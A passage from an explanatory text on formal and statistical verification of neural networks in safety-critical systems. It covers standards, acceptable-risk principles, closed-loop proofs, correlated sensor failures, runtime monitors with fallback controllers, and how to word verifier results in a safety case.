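Several newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of formal methods with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in 2023, and guidance on machine learning applications in 2024. *Science of Safe AI* also lists UL 4600 for autonomous driving, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI (ISO/IEC TR 5469), and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation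 Administration.

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing guidelines and standards offered only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation. A developer who plans to rely on a verifier's output would therefore benefit from agreeing with the assessor in advance how much it will count as evidence.

Regulators also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues describe four principles:

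| Principle | Where it applies | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Originally UK law, now many fields, including nuclear energy | Reducing the risk further would take unreasonable cost or effort |
| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | French railways | The new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones |
| Substantially equivalent | US medical devices | The device is equivalent to one already on the market |
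| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Not tied to one field | The system adds no significant risk for the group with the lowest natural death rate |

The principles that compare a new system with an old one favour statistical evidence, because the old system, perhaps a human driver or doctor, usually has a measured failure rate but no proof. ALARP can favour proofs, because a developer can hardly claim that settling the remaining queries is impracticable if it would take only one more day of computing.

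### From a component to a system

A proved bound on one component's output is easy to use when verifying the next component. If a verifier proves that a network's score never exceeds 2.5, an engineer can verify the next component for all scores up to 2.5. The two proofs together cover both components, provided that the second assumes no more than the first guarantees.

In a closed loop, the output of a controller affects its own later inputs. Suppose x₁ in the example network is the position of a machine, x₂ is an outside disturbance between −1 and 1, and the next position is

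x₁′ = ½x₁ + s(x)/5.

If the position starts between −1 and 1, and a verifier has proved that s lies between 0 and 2.5, the next position lies between −0.5 and 1. This is inside the original range, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. A single proof about the network therefore guarantees that the machine never leaves the range. With the looser bound s ≤ 3, the next position might be as high as 1.1, which the proof doesn't cover, so the argument fails after one step.

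Statistical guarantees are harder to use in a control loop. If each step breaks a requirement with probability at most 0.1%, adding up the probabilities gives a bound of 100% on the chance of any violation after 1,000 steps, which takes less than two minutes at ten steps per second. The controller also influences which inputs it receives. A small steering error can leave a car's camera at an unusual angle to the road, so inputs sampled from normal driving no longer represent what the network receives.

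A better approach is to treat a whole journey as one sample. If 2,995 independently simulated journeys contain no failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of journeys from that simulator fail. This holds however the steps within a journey depend on one another. Lindemann and colleagues distinguish offline verification of this kind from online verification, which uses the observed first part of a run to check whether the rest will meet the requirement. They recommend using both.

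*Science of Safe AI* notes that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine in systems that mix AI with ordinary software. Traditional verification can assume that each verified part always meets its specification, but a network that errs once in 1,000 uses breaks that assumption. Safety engineers often handle failure rates with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to an accident. Suppose a car hits an obstacle if its camera network and radar both miss it, or if its brakes fail. Each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the brakes fail once in ten million uses. If all failures are independent, the probability of hitting an obstacle is about 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

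The sensors may well not fail independently. If all their misses occur in the 1% of situations with heavy fog, where each sensor misses 10% of obstacles, both miss an obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Each sensor's average miss rate is unchanged, but the probability that both miss is 100 times higher than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini warned about this effect in 1993 for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

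Where failures may be related in this way, Bensalem and colleagues recommend basing the analysis on a claim about the current input, such as a camera image, rather than on the network's average error rate over all inputs. In the example, an analysis that accounted for the fog would use 10% for both sensors.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and can switch it to a safer fallback. In the combined argument, a monitor could send the unproved 3% of inputs to a simple backup controller instead of the network. The engineer would then no longer need the 2,995 tests of the network, but would have to show that the backup controller is safe on those inputs. If the backup controller is safe, an adversary can't cause a failure by choosing unproved inputs, but may still be able to keep the system in fallback mode, which could make the system useless.

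This works if the monitor can easily tell whether an input is in the proved part, as it can when that part is a box of speeds and distances. For images, Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that records how the network behaves on known data, groups similar cases, and draws a box around each group in the network's internal values. It accepts a new input if the network's values for it fall in a box of correct decisions, and rejects it if they fall in a box of incorrect ones.

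Such a monitor has two sources of error. A box meant to contain only correct decisions may contain some wrong ones, and a new input may fall outside every box. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a statistical bound for each but leave the formula that combines them to future work. Adding the probabilities of the ways the system can fail gives an upper bound on its failure rate. If the monitor accepts a wrong decision on 0.01% of demands and sends 5% of demands to a fallback that fails on 0.1% of them, the system fails on at most 0.01% + 0.005% = 0.015% of demands. The 0.1% has to be the fallback's failure rate on the rejected inputs, which are probably harder than average.

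A monitor that rejects everything is safe but useless, so a safety claim should include the share of inputs the monitor accepts. Monitors also don't have the correct answers at run time. They can detect an unfamiliar image or a speed above the limit, but they can't directly check whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. Engineers therefore also monitor the whole system for violations that are easier to recognise, such as getting too close to any object.

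### Wording the results in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Dong and colleagues use a common format with claims, arguments and evidence. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is vague, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting them makes it safe enough. A verifier's result is evidence near the bottom of this structure, and it should be worded to show which side-claims it depends on.

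| Result for the example network | Suggested wording | Side-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | "Verifier V proved that network file F gives a score of at most 2.5 for every input in the square, in exact arithmetic." | The square contains every input the system can receive. Rounding in the deployed program does not matter. |
| Counterexample | "The deployed program returns a score of 2 at (1, 0), above the limit of 1.9." | None for the failure itself. To dismiss it, the case must show that the input cannot occur. |
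| One-sided bound | "The score never exceeds 3. It may never reach 3." | Scores up to 3 are harmless. |
| Anytime bounds | "The highest score is between 2 and 2.4. The run stopped before the bounds met." | Scores up to 2.4 are harmless. |
| Statistical test | "None of 2,995 inputs drawn independently from distribution D exceeded the limit. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of inputs from D do." | D matches operational use. The testers fixed the sample size in advance. The network has not changed since. |
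| No result | "The verifier settled 188 of 200 regions. This argument treats the other 12 as unsafe." | The system avoids those 12 regions or has a safe fallback there. |

The proof, the one-sided bound and the anytime bounds all need the side-claims about the square and rounding, which the table gives only once. The word "verified" is best avoided on its own, because a reader can't tell whether the evidence is a proof, a sample or a search that found nothing. "94% verified" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a tool proved 94% of the queries or that 94% of operational use falls in the proved part, and these percentages can be very different.

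"Confidence" also needs care, because assessors use the word both in the statistical sense and for their own degree of belief in a claim, after considering possible bugs, an inaccurate profile and everything else that could be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for treating this second kind of confidence formally, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

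A small doubt about a claim can have a large effect on a safety case. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, but has no idea how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.01%. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt about the claim. Further tests that lowered the claimed rate to one in a million would leave the total at about 1%, unless they also reduced that doubt.
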